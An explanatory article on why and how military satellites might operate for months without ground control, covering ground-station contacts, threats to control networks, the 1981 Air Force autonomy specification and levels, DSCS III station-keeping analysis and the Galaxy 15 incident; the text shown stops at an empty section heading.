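# Military satellites that run for months without ground control

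## What ground crews do for a military satellite and why forces want to depend on them less

Military satellites relay communications, photograph the ground, detect missile launches and broadcast the timing signals that navigation receivers need. Nearly all of them depend on ground crews to track them, correct their orbits, look after their equipment and load their next tasks. Armed forces have long wanted satellites that can do without this help for weeks or months. In 1981, the US Air Force set a goal of six months' operation without commands or data from the ground. The US Space Force, which Congress created in 2019, now runs most US military satellites and still wants much the same thing.

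Engineers divide a satellite into two parts, the bus and the payload. The bus holds the power supply, heaters, radiators, thrusters, computer and control radio that keep the satellite working and correctly pointed. The payload is the equipment that carries out the mission, such as a camera, a missile-warning sensor or a communications relay. A satellite can fly safely for years after its payload fails, but if the bus fails, the payload stops working too.

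The ground segment consists of the antennas, control centres, connecting lines and crews on Earth that support the bus and payload. Controlling a satellite is separate from using it. A ship's crew that sends a message through a communications satellite is using the payload, while a control crew in Colorado communicates with the bus, often through a different antenna on a different frequency.

How often a crew can reach a satellite depends on its orbit. Satellites in low orbit, up to about 2,000 km, circle the Earth in roughly 90 minutes to two hours, and forces use them for imaging and increasingly for communications. GPS satellites fly in medium orbit at about 20,200 km and circle the Earth twice a day. A geostationary satellite, 35,786 km above the equator, orbits at the same rate as the Earth turns, so it stays over one spot. Geostationary satellites sit too low on the horizon to be much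 use in the far north, so a few military satellites follow long elliptical orbits that keep them above that region for hours.

### One contact, step by step

A contact is a period in which a ground station can exchange commands and measurements with a satellite. Most US military satellites get at least some of their contacts through the Satellite Control Network, a shared system that dates from 1959. It has 19 dish antennas at seven sites around the world, a main control centre at Schriever Space Force Base in Colorado and a backup at Vandenberg in California. GAO's *Satellite Control Network* (2023), an audit by the US Congress's watchdog agency, divides the network's work into tracking (finding where the satellite is), telemetry (collecting reports on its health) and commanding (sending it instructions).

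Well before a satellite comes into view, its crew requests an antenna and a time. According to a U.S. Air Force manual, software compares the requests, flags conflicts and publishes a schedule once the users have resolved them. The schedule has the force of an order, and the U.S. Space Force's fact sheet on the unit in charge, *22nd Space Operations Squadron*, calls it the Space Access Tasking Order. Each contact begins with a "pre-pass", normally ten minutes, in which the station and the control centre set up their equipment and check the connection.

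To acquire the signal, the station points its dish at the place on the horizon where the satellite should rise, which it predicts from the satellite's ephemeris, the data on its current and future positions. A low satellite approaches at about 7 km per second. This raises the frequency of a 2.2 GHz radio signal by about 50 kHz, so the receiver has to search around the expected frequency before it locks on. The dish then follows the satellite across the sky.

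The satellite next transmits telemetry, including battery voltages, temperatures, tank pressures, wheel speeds and the state of its computer. Software at the control centre compares each value with its permitted range, and the crew looks at any that fall outside it. Meanwhile, the station measures its distance from the satellite by sending up a coded signal, which the satellite's radio returns at once. Half the round-trip time multiplied by the speed of light gives the distance, so a timing error of one microsecond shifts the answer by 150 metres. One distance measurement only places the satellite somewhere on a sphere around the station, so analysts need many of them, along with the dish's pointing angles and the signal's changing frequency, to compute an orbit.

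The crew then uploads commands. A few take effect immediately, but most go into memory to run at a set time, such as turning the camera at 14:02, starting the heater at 14:30 or firing a thruster the next day. The upload often includes a fresh ephemeris, because the satellite needs its own position to aim its antennas and sensors. Finally, the satellite sends back a count or checksum of what it received, which the crew compares with what it sent, and telemetry shows whether the immediate commands worked. If the satellite sets before the check is complete, the crew finishes on the next contact.

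### The crew's other work

Much of the labour happens between contacts. Wright (1984), in *Artificial Intelligence in Space Platforms*, a thesis at the Air Force Institute of Technology, followed the process for a geostationary communications satellite called DSCS III. Ground stations collected tracking data, teams of orbital analysts worked out how far the satellite had strayed and which engine burn would bring it back, and a control centre sent the burn. Engineers call these small corrections station-keeping, and in Wright's day the ground did all of it. The rhythm differs between satellites, but a typical division of the work looks like this:

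| When | Job | What happens if nobody does it |
|---|---|---|
| Daily | Read health telemetry | A weakening battery or a sticking valve goes unnoticed |
| Daily | Track the satellite and refresh its ephemeris | Pointing and antenna predictions slowly go wrong |
| Daily | Load the payload's schedule | The payload runs out of assigned work |
| Every week or few weeks | Plan and command station-keeping burns | A geostationary satellite drifts out of its slot |
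| Every week or few weeks | Study trends, recalibrate sensors and clocks | Small errors build up |
| After a failure | Find the cause, switch to backup equipment, restart the mission | The satellite stays in safe mode, a minimal state in which it protects itself and waits |
| After a failure | Search for and recover a tumbling or lost satellite | The owner may lose it for good |

The jobs in the last two rows take few hours but account for much of the value. The Defense Department told GAO that the network's emergency support saves more than $4 billion worth of satellites each fiscal year. These jobs are also the hardest to automate because they require a diagnosis that nobody wrote down beforehand.

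### How much contact an orbit allows

For a circular orbit the period follows from the distance $a$ to the Earth's centre and the Earth's gravitational constant $\mu$:

$$T = 2\pi\sqrt{a^3/\mu}$$

At 500 km altitude, $a$ is about 6,878 km and $\mu$ is 398,600 km³/s², which gives an orbital period of 5,677 seconds, or just under 95 minutes. The satellite orbits Earth about 15 times a day. In practice, a ground station can use it only while it is at least a few degrees above the horizon, clear of hills and buildings. With a limit of 5 degrees, a satellite that passes straight overhead stays in view for 35 of the 360 degrees of its orbit, or a little over nine minutes. Most passes are off to one side and therefore shorter.

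The satellite also doesn't come within range of a ground station on every orbit. The Earth turns almost 24 degrees under it on each circuit, so a station in the middle latitudes gets around four usable passes a day from a near-polar orbit, typically two in a row and then two more about half a day later. Four ten-minute passes give 40 minutes of contact, less than 3 percent of the day, and the longest gap lasts about ten hours. A fault just after the second pass of a pair can go unnoticed for that whole gap. In *Advanced Spacecraft Technology Program*, a 1999 article on spacecraft engineering at the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory, Jenkins gave this as a reason even simple spacecraft need considerable autonomy. Stations elsewhere shorten the gap, and one near a pole can contact a polar satellite on almost every orbit.

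A geostationary satellite stays in constant view of the same ground stations. A radio signal takes 0.12 seconds to travel the 35,786 km to a station directly below it, or about 0.14 seconds to one at the edge of its view. A command and its acknowledgement take roughly a quarter of a second, so a crew can work on a fault almost in real time. Signal delay forces probes to other planets to operate autonomously, but it is not a reason for autonomy in geostationary orbit. However, a dish can serve only one satellite at a time, and most geostationary satellites on the shared network do not have one to themselves all day, so their crews book slots as other crews do.

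### Automation and autonomy

Automation, on the ground or on board, means carrying out steps that somebody fixed in advance. Autonomy means that the satellite chooses its actions from what it senses, without the ground. A satellite that works through two weeks of timed commands is automated. If one of the flywheels that turn it seizes on the third day, the remaining commands will still include turns that it can no longer make. An autonomous satellite would detect the wrong motion, switch to a spare wheel and drop the tasks it could not complete. A rule that switches off the payload when the battery runs low is one borderline case. An engineer wrote the rule, but the satellite's own measurement triggers it with nobody watching, so it counts as the simplest kind of autonomy.

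Much current US spending goes to ground automation. GAO described upgrades that let antennas run contacts automatically, where older equipment needed more human help, and a planned scheduling system that would automatically reassign antennas as conditions changed. The Space Force's 2027 budget request includes an effort called "Automate Sat C2", which Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Space Force Poised for 80 Percent Funding Boost in 2027 Budget* linked to satellite command and control. These tools may well reduce the number of operators, but they stop working if the control centre goes off the air, so a force that wants its satellites to outlast their control centres has to put the automation on board.

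### Why the ground is the weak point

In 1984, Wright called ground control centres the "least survivable link" in the space network. In the 2026 war between the United States and Iran, both sides have treated ground equipment for space as a target.

The clearest case is Iran's. According to The Spectator, primary US targets included the Mahdasht Space Center, Iran's hub for controlling its satellites and receiving their pictures, and newer stations at Salmas and Chenaran. DefenseScoop (2026) reported that a US commander said American forces had also struck "Iran's equivalent of Space Command".

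Iran aimed at American ground equipment too. *Iranian strikes target the infrastructure behind US airpower* (Scanlon, 2026) listed radars and satellite communications among the targets at bases in five Gulf countries. At the US Fifth Fleet's headquarters in Bahrain, a one-way attack drone hit one of two large satellite terminals under protective domes, and images from the next day showed the other destroyed as well, according to a New York Times analysis cited in Business Today's *Iran strikes US military communication infra in Bahrain, Kuwait, Saudi Arabia, UAE*. By the end of October, an Associated Press investigation had counted more than 115 Iranian strikes on 26 sites, according to Ynet's *First the radars, then the rest* (2026). The Bahrain terminals carried users' traffic and were not part of the Satellite Control Network, which has no site in the Gulf. But their destruction suggests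 that a cheap drone can easily destroy a large fixed dish, and the dishes that control satellites are no sturdier. Brig. Gen. Christopher Fernengel, who directs plans and programmes at Space Force headquarters, said in SpaceNews' *Space Force plans nationwide network of resilient operations centers* that space operations centres had also become targets in the war.

Hackers can disrupt a satellite service through its ground network. On 24 February 2022, the day Russia invaded Ukraine, intruders got into the ground network of KA-SAT, a commercial broadband satellite. Viasat, the owner, traced the break-in to a badly configured remote-access device, which let the attackers into the part of the network that manages customers' equipment. From there they sent valid management commands that overwrote the memory of tens of thousands of modems. About 5,800 German wind turbines lost their remote connection,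 and Viasat shipped some 30,000 replacement routers, as The Record reported. Britain, the European Union and the United States blamed Russia. The attackers did not touch the satellite or its own ground infrastructure, according to BTW Media's account of the company's findings, but an intruder with the same access to a satellite control network could do worse. Autonomy gives only partial protection, since a satellite that can run alone for months will normally still accept a correctly signed command from the ground.

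Jamming is even simpler. A transmitter near the station or within the satellite's view covers the control signal with noise on the same frequency. The Space Force also faces competition for frequencies in peacetime. Col. Patrick Little, who manages the programme, said in Breaking Defense's *Space Force to get NOAA antennas to supplement Satellite Control Network* (2025) that most other countries are withdrawing the frequencies that many of the network's signals use and selling them for other purposes.

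### An overbooked network

The network is short of capacity even when nobody is attacking it. It schedules contacts for more than 190 satellites, according to the U.S. Space Force's *Space Delta 6* fact sheet. GAO's audit puts its load at more than 164,000 contacts a year, which is about 450 a day, or roughly one an hour for each dish. Between fiscal years 2012 and 2021, its antennas were in use or down for maintenance 75 percent of the time on average, and the Space Force treats anything above 70 percent as a sign of strain.

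That percentage understates demand because it leaves out contacts that schedulers cancelled. From January 2021 to June 2022, they recorded 15,780 "conflict deletes", in which two users wanted the same antenna or an emergency displaced a routine check. That is about 29 a day, or one for every 16 contacts that took place. Schedulers can often move the displaced contact to another time. When they cannot, they use a priority table to decide which contact goes ahead, and one squadron that runs communications satellites told GAO that it had lost non-critical requests many times since 2021. High use also leaves less time for maintenance, and one antenna stayed out of service for 18 months.

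Demand on the network has kept growing, from 13 launches supported in fiscal 2012 to 42 in fiscal 2022. Its operators estimated that they would need 16 more dishes to keep up. In September 2026, ExecutiveGov's *Air Force SCAR Program Expands Commercial Satcom Strategy* still put the total at 19 dishes.

During the COVID-19 pandemic, however, satellite crews cut back their contacts and use of the network fell to around 40 percent, according to GAO's report. The network's operators concluded that many contacts had not been critical. Part of the overload is therefore habit, and the Space Force recovered about 12 percent of capacity just by asking users to request less. The pandemic cutback also suggests that existing satellites can manage with noticeably less contact than they get, though skipping routine checks for a while is much less demanding than operating for months without ground control.

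Any weakness in this network also affects the satellites that need it and the forces that rely on them. Frank Calvelli, then the Air Force's senior official for buying space systems, told a defence technology conference in August 2024 that he could envision satellites "not needing operators" in 10 or 15 years (2034 to 2039), according to Defense One's *Near-autonomous satellites could be coming in a decade, Space Force envisions*. His reason was that ground antennas and stations are at risk in a conflict. This was a personal forecast, with no programme or budget attached. He also spoke of getting "human control out of the loop", which raises the separate question of what a satellite may do without human approval.

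### The case for fixing the ground instead

Calvelli's reason arguably supports improving communications with the ground rather than making satellites more autonomous. If antennas are few and exposed, a force can get more of them, move them or route traffic around them, and keep people in charge of expensive satellites. Crews can repair or replace a dish, but they can rarely do the same for a satellite with faulty software.

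Renting is the quickest way to get more antennas. The Space Force's Joint Antenna Marketplace matches military control centres with commercial and government dishes, and Little said commanders could use it to increase capacity in a war. In August 2025 a prototype connected a military control centre to one of its satellites in orbit. GAO reported that borrowing five antennas from the US weather agency, NOAA, could free 17 to 30 percent of the network's capacity. This would cost an estimated $16 per contact minute, compared with $8.75 on the network's own dishes.

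Using commercial ground stations creates security risks and compatibility problems. SatNews' *Commercial Satellite Ground Stations in Defense Missions* (2025) asked in its subtitle whether they are a strategic asset or a hidden vulnerability, and the KA-SAT break-in shows why security is a concern. Every provider is another network to secure, and the Space Force has to approve each connection. GAO reported in 2023 that most commercial providers do not transmit in the military network's frequency band. Officials had so far identified at least three compatible providers, with five antennas between them.

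Mobile ground stations are harder to target than fixed ones. The Space Force planned four transportable units for the existing network, the first for Diego Garcia in the Indian Ocean. In 2022 it also ordered 12 transportable antennas for $1.4 billion, each with an electronically steered beam that could serve 18 to 20 satellites at once. The contract grew to $1.7 billion, and by March 2026 the maker had delivered none of the antennas, Erwin (2026) reported in *Space Force rethinks satellite ground station strategy*. The Space Force cancelled the contract that month, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Space Force Resets Modernization Plan for Its Aging Satellite Control Network*, and has since begun looking for commercial antennas to buy or lease. This record counts against the argument that ground stations carry less technical risk than autonomy.

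Control centres are also targets, so extra dishes help little if they all connect to one building in Colorado. The Space Force wants as many as ten dispersed operations centres and has asked for about $1 billion for four of them in 2027.

Relay satellites offer the most complete alternative. With a crosslink, a direct radio or laser link between satellites, a low satellite could reach its crew at any time through whichever station was still working, which would end the ten-hour silence. The Space Force is reorganising its relay effort. In April, officials said that the next batch of its existing relay constellation had no funding and that a new constellation, the "backbone" of a wider Space Data Network, would take over its requirements, according to Breaking Defense (2026). Relays still need people on the ground, however. In November the Space Force hired Viasat, under a contract worth up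 to $450 million, to build a ground operations centre for the backbone, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon to Establish Space Data Network Operations Center to Support Golden Dome*.

For outages of hours or a few days, these measures may well provide as much resilience as autonomy would. They also help satellites already in orbit, many of which will never get new on-board equipment. But they all work by making a loss of contact less likely. If an enemy does cut a satellite off for weeks, the satellite has to operate with only what its builders put on board.

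## What a satellite needs in order to run for six months unattended

A detailed specification for such a satellite has existed since 1981. In March 1980 the Air Force's Office of Scientific Research asked the Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL), the NASA centre that builds planetary probes, to lead a study of satellites that maintain themselves. JPL's Voyager probes already had to handle some of their own faults, because a radio signal from Earth took more than half an hour to reach them. *Final Report of the Autonomous Spacecraft Maintenance Study Group* (Marshall and Low, 1981) sets out a plan for a laboratory demonstration by 1985 and operational satellites by 1989, at a cost of about $36 million over five years. The group compared six spacecraft, including GPS, a Navy communications satellite and Voyager. None could operate fully without ground control, mainly because no customer had required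 it.

Meanwhile the Air Force's Space Division, which bought its satellites, had started a programme of its own and hired JPL to write the requirements. Marshall (1981), in *Goals for Air Force Autonomous Spacecraft*, listed the programme's aims in order of priority:

1. Survive failures on board.
2. Survive hostile acts.
3. Depend less on ground stations, so that the system could recover if an enemy disabled them.
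4. By fiscal year 1987, achieve a first ability to maintain a satellite's health and ephemeris on board, so that satellites launched after that date could work unattended for about six months.

The specification listed cheaper ground operations last, as an additional goal outside the ranking. A feature that reduced the need for operators but made the satellite more likely to fail would therefore have gone against the specification.

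### The requirements

The central requirement is that the satellite must work with no loss of performance for 60 days after its last update from the ground, and must keep its most important functions within mission-specific limits for up to six months. The study group had proposed a uniform limit of 10 percent degradation over the six months, though it admitted that the figure was somewhat arbitrary.

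Marshall also required the ground to keep final authority over the satellite. The satellite had to be ready to receive commands at any time, and no fault or series of separate faults could block the ground's control. Engineers also had to be able to rewrite the autonomous software from the ground. Marshall and Low reasoned that on-board software might mark a healthy component as failed, and a ground crew that could reverse the decision would get the component back.

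A crew returning after months also needs to know what has happened, including why the satellite is running on its last spare computer, if it is. Marshall therefore required an audit trail, a stored record of measurements, diagnoses and actions that would let engineers reconstruct up to six months of unattended operation. The satellite also had to send a message at the first opportunity after any action it took to manage itself.

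Other requirements were that autonomy not reduce the satellite's performance, use up its consumables faster or add much to the time needed for checks after launch. Fault detectors had to keep false alarms to a minimum, since a needless switch to a spare reduces the margin the satellite may need later.

### The scale from 0 to 10

To compare designs, Marshall defined a scale of autonomy that runs from 0 to 10. Each level includes the abilities of those below it.

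| Level | What the satellite can do by itself |
|---|---|
| 0 | Carry out each command as it arrives, with no spare units and no control of its own attitude |
| 1 | Control its attitude and run a stored list of timed commands |
| 2 | Carry spare units, which the ground must switch on |
| 3 | Detect certain dangerous faults and go into safe mode |
| 4 | Start stored commands when it senses an event, and check new ones for errors |
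| 5 | Switch to a spare after any fault on a list that engineers drew up in advance, and continue the mission |
| 6 | Turn a general request from the ground into detailed commands, and check them before use |
| 7 | Respond to foreseen changes around it, for example by changing orbit to avoid a threat |
| 8 | Keep working despite design errors that nobody has found |
| 9 | Work with other satellites and reorganise when one of them fails |
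| 10 | Revise its own tasks after changes that nobody foresaw |

Suppose one of the flywheels that turn the satellite seizes. A Level 2 satellite depends on its ground crew to notice the problem and switch on the spare wheel. A Level 3 satellite detects the fault and goes into safe mode, where it may survive for six months but does no useful work. A Level 5 satellite switches to the spare and resumes its mission. The Air Force set its goal at about Level 5 for this reason.

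Level 5 covers only faults that somebody has foreseen. The study group wanted at least a 98 percent chance that engineers had anticipated any given failure. If a satellite suffered five independent failures in its life, the chance that engineers had anticipated all five would be 0.98⁵, or about 90 percent, at that minimum. When a fault was unforeseen, Marshall and Low wanted the satellite to recognise that it could not solve the problem, protect itself and wait for help from the ground. A satellite that met the specification could therefore still spend part of a six-month outage in safe mode.

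### How far DSCS III fell short

JPL then applied the goals to DSCS III, the geostationary communications satellite whose station-keeping Wright described. Pivirotto (1981) reported the results that August in *Assessment of Autonomous Options for the DSCS III Satellite System*. Her team worked almost entirely from documents, because the builder, General Electric, was busy with the first satellite and the Air Force's side had asked JPL not to contact its engineers. The findings on the existing design are detailed, but the cost estimates are rough.

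The satellite's functions ranged from Level 0 to Level 5 and averaged about 2 or 3. Pivirotto concluded that the existing design could not run without the ground for even 60 days. The satellite was strongest in the bus's minute-to-minute services, with hard-wired circuits handling much of the power and temperature control and a computer keeping the satellite correctly pointed. It was much weaker at managing its supplies and repairing itself, and it had no station-keeping or ephemeris of its own.

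The second volume of *Assessment of Autonomous Options for the DSCS III Satellite System* (Pivirotto and Marcucci, 1981) describes the detailed judgements that the ground crew made. The crew calculated how far each battery would discharge on the next orbit and commanded the satellite to shed load if the discharge would exceed 80 percent. They chose which of four fuel tanks to draw from, so that the satellite's centre of mass stayed within 2.5 mm of its intended position along one axis. Each thruster could fire 42,000 pulses in its life, and the crew had to estimate the running total from other measurements. They also handled almost all recovery from unexpected faults.

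During an outage, some of the satellite's existing protections would have ended its mission early. A timer started when the batteries began to discharge, and after 80 minutes the satellite turned off its payload, sent an alert and waited for instructions. It did the same if it lost the signal indicating that the Earth was in view. Pivirotto pointed out that both triggers could shut off the payload unnecessarily, for example when the signal was faulty but the satellite was still pointing at Earth. A false alarm interrupts service for some hours when a crew is available, but in a six-month outage it could interrupt service until the outage ended.

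New software alone would not have helped much. The satellite had one computer with about 1,000 words of memory that engineers could rewrite in flight, plus an identical backup. Voyager used about 1,000 words just for its attitude-control fault routines, and it had a second computer to supervise them.

### What Level 5 would have cost

Pivirotto estimated that Level 5 autonomy would add 55 to 131 kg (roughly 6 to 15 percent) to a satellite with a dry mass of up to 860 kg, and would increase its power needs by 47 to 127 watts (roughly 5 to 14 percent). These figures exclude changes to the structure, extra fuel to move the heavier satellite and any additional health sensors. More autonomy in the control radio could add up to 35 kg and 52 watts.

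Most of the satellite's new self-repair ability would have added fairly little weight and used fairly little power. A computer to manage the spare units would have weighed an estimated 6 to 12 kg and used 8 to 12 watts. The sensors for finding the satellite's position would have weighed 20 to 55 kg and used 24 to 90 watts, at least half of the total increase in power. Pivirotto's team classed managing spares as a modest change and station-keeping as an extensive one.

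The team also measured complexity by counting active processors and the information they held. A Level 5 satellite might need as many as ten processors with about two million bits of working memory between them. Voyager had four processors with 349,000 bits, while Galileo, the Jupiter probe JPL was then building, had 18 with just under two million. JPL was finding the design and validation of Galileo's computers "formidable", and Pivirotto expected a Level 5 satellite to be about as hard. She thought software and validation would probably cause more trouble than hardware.

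Two million bits is 250 kilobytes, a trivial amount of memory now, and the mass and power estimates are similarly outdated. Validation has become easier by much less, because engineers still have to show that the software will choose correctly in combinations of faults they may never be able to reproduce on the ground.

For the late 1980s, the Air Force was already planning DSCS III satellites that would weigh as much as 1,200 kg and have their own fault protection and station-keeping. Pivirotto called the additions for autonomy relatively modest beside those changes and favoured introducing autonomy in stages, as the design changed for other reasons.

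### How quickly a satellite leaves its slot

Station-keeping limits how long a conventional geostationary satellite can go without its ground crew. The ITU (1992), the United Nations agency that coordinates radio frequencies and orbital positions, recommends that communications satellites stay within 0.1 degrees of their assigned longitude to avoid interfering with their neighbours. That allows them to drift about 74 km to either side.

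The Earth's gravity pushes satellites out of these slots because the equator is not a perfect circle. The uneven pull speeds a satellite up or slows it down very slightly, depending on its longitude. A satellite that gains speed rises into a higher orbit, where each circuit takes longer, so it falls behind the turning Earth and drifts west. For a push $a_t$ along the direction of flight and an orbital radius $r$, the longitude $\lambda$ accelerates at

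$$\ddot{\lambda} = -\frac{3a_t}{r}$$

in radians per second squared. Woo and Buckwalter (2021), in *Geostationary Satellite Station Keeping Robustness to Loss of Ground Control*, put the strongest push at 65.6 billionths of a metre per second squared, near longitude 117° E. With $r$ = 42,164 km, this works out at 0.0020 degrees per day squared. Near 34° E, where the push in the opposite direction peaks, the figure is 0.0018. A simpler model that treats the equator as an ellipse gives a maximum of 0.0017.

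A satellite that starts at rest in the middle of its slot moves by half the acceleration multiplied by the square of the time. The time to drift a distance $\Delta\lambda$ is therefore

$$t = \sqrt{\frac{2\Delta\lambda}{|\ddot{\lambda}|}}$$

A satellite at 117° E would drift 0.1 degrees in 10 days, or in about 11 days using the simpler model's 0.0017 degrees per day squared. After 60 days, it would be about 3.6 degrees from its starting position. The push that causes this drift vanishes near 75° E and 105° W, where a satellite tends to stay put, but only a few satellites can use those positions.

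Crews can go longer between burns by using the whole width of the slot. They place the satellite at one edge with a small velocity against the push, so that it coasts to the other edge, stops and drifts back. At 117° E the round trip takes about 28 days in theory. Pivirotto and Marcucci estimated that DSCS III satellites at about three-quarters of longitudes would need a burn every 30 to 60 days on the most optimistic assumptions, and every 10 to 15 days after allowing for real errors.

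The largest errors come from the burns that control north-south movement. In Woo and Buckwalter's example, a north-south burn changes the satellite's velocity by almost 2 metres per second, while the east-west burn that holds its longitude for two weeks needs only 0.08. If 0.1 percent of the larger burn goes in the wrong direction, it changes the size of the orbit by about 50 metres. The ITU's rule is that each kilometre of error causes a drift of 0.013 degrees a day, so the satellite drifts an extra 0.04 degrees in 60 days.

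Woo, of South Korea's defence research agency, and Buckwalter simulated how long existing satellites could hold their slots if a war cut them off from ground control. They assumed the loss came at a bad moment, the day after a north-south burn and before the crew had corrected its side effects. With no burns stored on board, the satellite could leave a ±0.1 degree slot in a little under five days. If the crew had loaded a series of east-west burns in advance, it stayed inside for almost 42 days, even with large errors. Adding north-south burns reduced this to about 35 days, because each one added its own error. The satellite could safely skip the north-south burns, since it took at least ten weeks to drift 0.1 degrees north or south.

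A satellite can hold its slot for about six weeks through automation alone, without sensing where it is. Woo and Buckwalter warned that the exact times depend on the satellite. The technique costs almost nothing and works with satellites already in orbit, but it falls short of 60 days, and timed burns become dangerous if a thruster fails and the satellite does not detect the failure.

How much a departure matters depends on who is using the satellite. DSCS III served antennas ranging from 84 cm wide on aircraft to 18 metres wide at fixed sites. The largest dish has a beam only about 0.15 degrees across at the satellite's frequencies, so if it pointed at a fixed spot, it could lose a satellite that strayed by 0.1 degrees. The aircraft antenna's beam is more than 3 degrees across, so the same movement would hardly affect it. A commander in a war might well accept interference with a neighbouring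 satellite, and the ITU's recommendation allows a wider range where this causes no unacceptable interference.

### Why 60 days is nearly as hard as six months

Pivirotto found that the 60-day and six-month goals placed basically the same demands on the design. A burn is due every 10 to 15 days, so a 60-day outage includes four to six, and the ground crew cannot do any of them early or late. The satellite has to find its position, plan each burn, fire the right thrusters and check the result. A satellite with the sensors and computer to do this four times can also do it 15 times.

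A satellite that has to survive 60 days already needs the detectors, switches and software for every fault on the list, because a part can fail on the second day as easily as on the hundredth. A longer period only makes it more likely that the satellite will use them. If the chance of a fault in 60 days were 5 percent, it would be about 14 percent in 180 days at the same rate.

Some needs grow the longer a satellite runs unattended. Pivirotto's team estimated that 60 days of fault records would take up about a million bits, and six months of records would take up more. Errors in the satellite's estimate of its own orbit also build up, which is one reason the specification allowed some loss of performance after day 60. Pivirotto assumed that ground controllers would keep updating that estimate until a conflict began. A satellite that had to work out its starting position from nothing might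 need more than Level 5.

The large increase in equipment cost comes somewhere around six weeks, when timed commands can no longer hold the orbit and the satellite has to measure and correct it by itself. Equipping a satellite for only two months of independence, rather than six, therefore saves little money.

### Galaxy 15

The failure of Galaxy 15 in 2010 shows what happens to a geostationary satellite without ground control. The commercial satellite, which carried television channels for North America from 133° W, stopped responding to commands at 09:48 UTC on 5 April, according to *Space Weather Conditions at the Time of the Galaxy 15 Spacecraft Anomaly* (Denig, Green and colleagues, 2010). NASA lists the failure as a case of electric charge building up on a spacecraft, though SpaceNews reported that the exact cause of the discharge might never be known.

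Intelsat, the owner of Galaxy 15, sent the satellite between 150,000 and 200,000 commands without success, according to The Space Review's *Dealing with Galaxy 15* (2010). The rest of the satellite kept working. It kept its antennas pointed at the Earth and its solar panels at the Sun. Its payload, which Weeden compared to an "open microphone" in *A Summary of the Galaxy 15 Incident* (2011), rebroadcast any signal it received at the right frequency.

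Without station-keeping burns, Galaxy 15 drifted east towards the gravitational low point at 105° W. It reached the slot of its neighbour, AMC 11, around 23 May. The formula above predicts this quite well. At 133° W the acceleration is roughly 0.0014 degrees per day squared, which gives a drift of 1.6 degrees in 48 days, close to the 2 degrees between slots over North America. AMC 11 was using the same frequencies to supply channels to US cable networks. Its owner brought in another satellite and planned to switch the traffic between the two as Galaxy 15 went by.

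By December, Galaxy 15 had passed more than a dozen working satellites, and their operators reported no significant disruption, according to *Engineers back in contact with Galaxy 15* (Clark, 2010). Engineers had expected its reaction wheels, the flywheels that control its orientation, to reach their maximum speed by August. The satellite would then lose its lock on the Earth and the Sun, run down its batteries and shut off. This did not happen until mid-December. The electronics reset on 23 December, the satellite began accepting commands again, and Intelsat regained control.

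Galaxy 15's bus and payload ran for more than eight months without a command, two months longer than the Air Force's goal. During that time, one of its payloads broadcast corrections that make GPS accurate enough for aircraft. The US aviation authority had expected to lose that service within weeks, but it continued until 16 December, according to *Intelsat Re-establishes Contact with Rogue WAAS GEO Satellite* (2010).

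This result is encouraging for the parts of the bus that already work automatically, but it depended on luck. As far as anyone has reported, no second serious fault occurred, so the episode did not test whether the satellite could repair itself. The satellite also failed the specification from the first day, because its operators could neither steer it nor switch it off.

Because a restart cured the problem, a timer that restarted the radio after some days without commands might have ended the episode in April. But on a satellite designed for months of isolation, silence from the ground may be normal. Its software has to distinguish a broken receiver from a destroyed control centre, or at least respond to silence in a way that does no harm in either case.

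### What runs out first

The items below are listed roughly from shortest-lived to longest-lived, although the order changes with the mission. For example, the clock matters far more to a navigation satellite than to a communications relay.

| What runs out | How long it lasts without the ground | What happens then |
|---|---|---|
| Stored commands | From a day to a few weeks, depending on the last upload | An imaging satellite has no more assigned targets, while a simple relay can carry on |
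| Clock accuracy | About a day for precise navigation, or years for switching on a heater | A clock that is wrong by one part in a trillion adds 26 metres a day to a navigation user's distance error |
| Orbit knowledge | About five days at full accuracy for DSCS III, whose crew had to predict its distance to within 9.4 km that far ahead | Antenna pointing and the timing of burns get steadily worse |
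| Place in the slot | From 5 to 42 days in Woo and Buckwalter's simulations | The satellite interferes with its neighbours, and large fixed dishes lose it |
| Encryption keys | Whatever period the owner has set, which military owners do not normally publish | The satellite may reject genuine commands when its crew returns |
| Spare parts | No fixed time, since each failure uses one up | The next failure of the same unit reduces the mission or ends it |
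| Propellant | Years | The satellite can no longer hold its slot or, eventually, its attitude |

Propellant is the least pressing need because small corrections use so little of it. The first DSCS III was to carry 225 kg of fuel and needed only about 10 kg for ten years of east-west station-keeping, or about half a kilogram every six months. But a leak or a thruster that sticks open could waste years of fuel in a short time, so Marshall required the satellite to detect and isolate both leaks and failed thrusters by itself.

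Unlike the other items on the list, encryption keys expire when people decide they should. DSCS III received encrypted commands, as military satellites generally do. An owner could load enough keys for six months or let old ones stay valid during an outage. Either choice would give an enemy who captured a key more time to use it, but locking out the ground crew would violate the requirement for ground control.

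### What became of the 1989 target

The Air Force missed its 1989 target for operational autonomous satellites. In *The why and how of satellite autonomy*, Golden (1988) was still setting out the need for satellites that could manage without their usual control network. Engineers working on missile defence were at a similar stage around 1990. In *SDI Satellite Autonomy Using AI and Ada*, Fiala proposed a separate artificial-intelligence subsystem to help a satellite recover from selected failures, which is close to what Level 5 was meant to deliver.

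Campbell of the Aerospace Corporation, which advises the Air Force on space systems, and Gdanski of the Air Force's Phillips Laboratory reviewed the record on satellite autonomy at a NASA workshop in July 1991. *Requirements and Opportunities for Satellite Autonomy* (Campbell and Gdanski, 1992) reports that many Air Force studies had set out the requirements well, but that there had been few opportunities to put them into practice. It analyses the "missed opportunities" for lessons and describes new work at Phillips meant to reduce the risk of adopting the technology.

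Their account suggests that the main obstacle was getting autonomy into satellites that the Air Force was actually buying. The study group had foreseen this, and its first draft requirement would have made autonomy compulsory for every Air Force satellite launched after a set date. The group also warned that the programme would need a strong commitment from the service. Without a rule, each programme manager has good reason to leave autonomy to the next satellite. Adding it means accepting 100 kg of extra mass, a great deal of new software, a definite increase in cost and a risk of delay, all to protect against an outage that may never come.

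Technology also contributed to the delay. Marshall and Low thought the plan needed no breakthroughs, but it did need a computer that could keep working despite its own faults. The best candidate had passed laboratory tests, but engineers could not build a flight version because they could not get suitable radiation-resistant chips. The validation problem that Pivirotto identified also remained.

If Calvelli's forecast of satellites without operators proves right, they will arrive 45 to 50 years after the Air Force's original target date.

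## Keeping track of position and time without the ground

A satellite must determine its position before it can plan a station-keeping burn, aim a narrow antenna or photograph a target. Most satellites in low orbit can now do this with a small GPS receiver instead of the heavy, high-power sensors that Pivirotto's team expected in 1981. But the GPS satellites get their positions and clock corrections from the ground, normally once a day, so a satellite that navigates by GPS still depends on the GPS ground stations.

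### Predict, measure, correct

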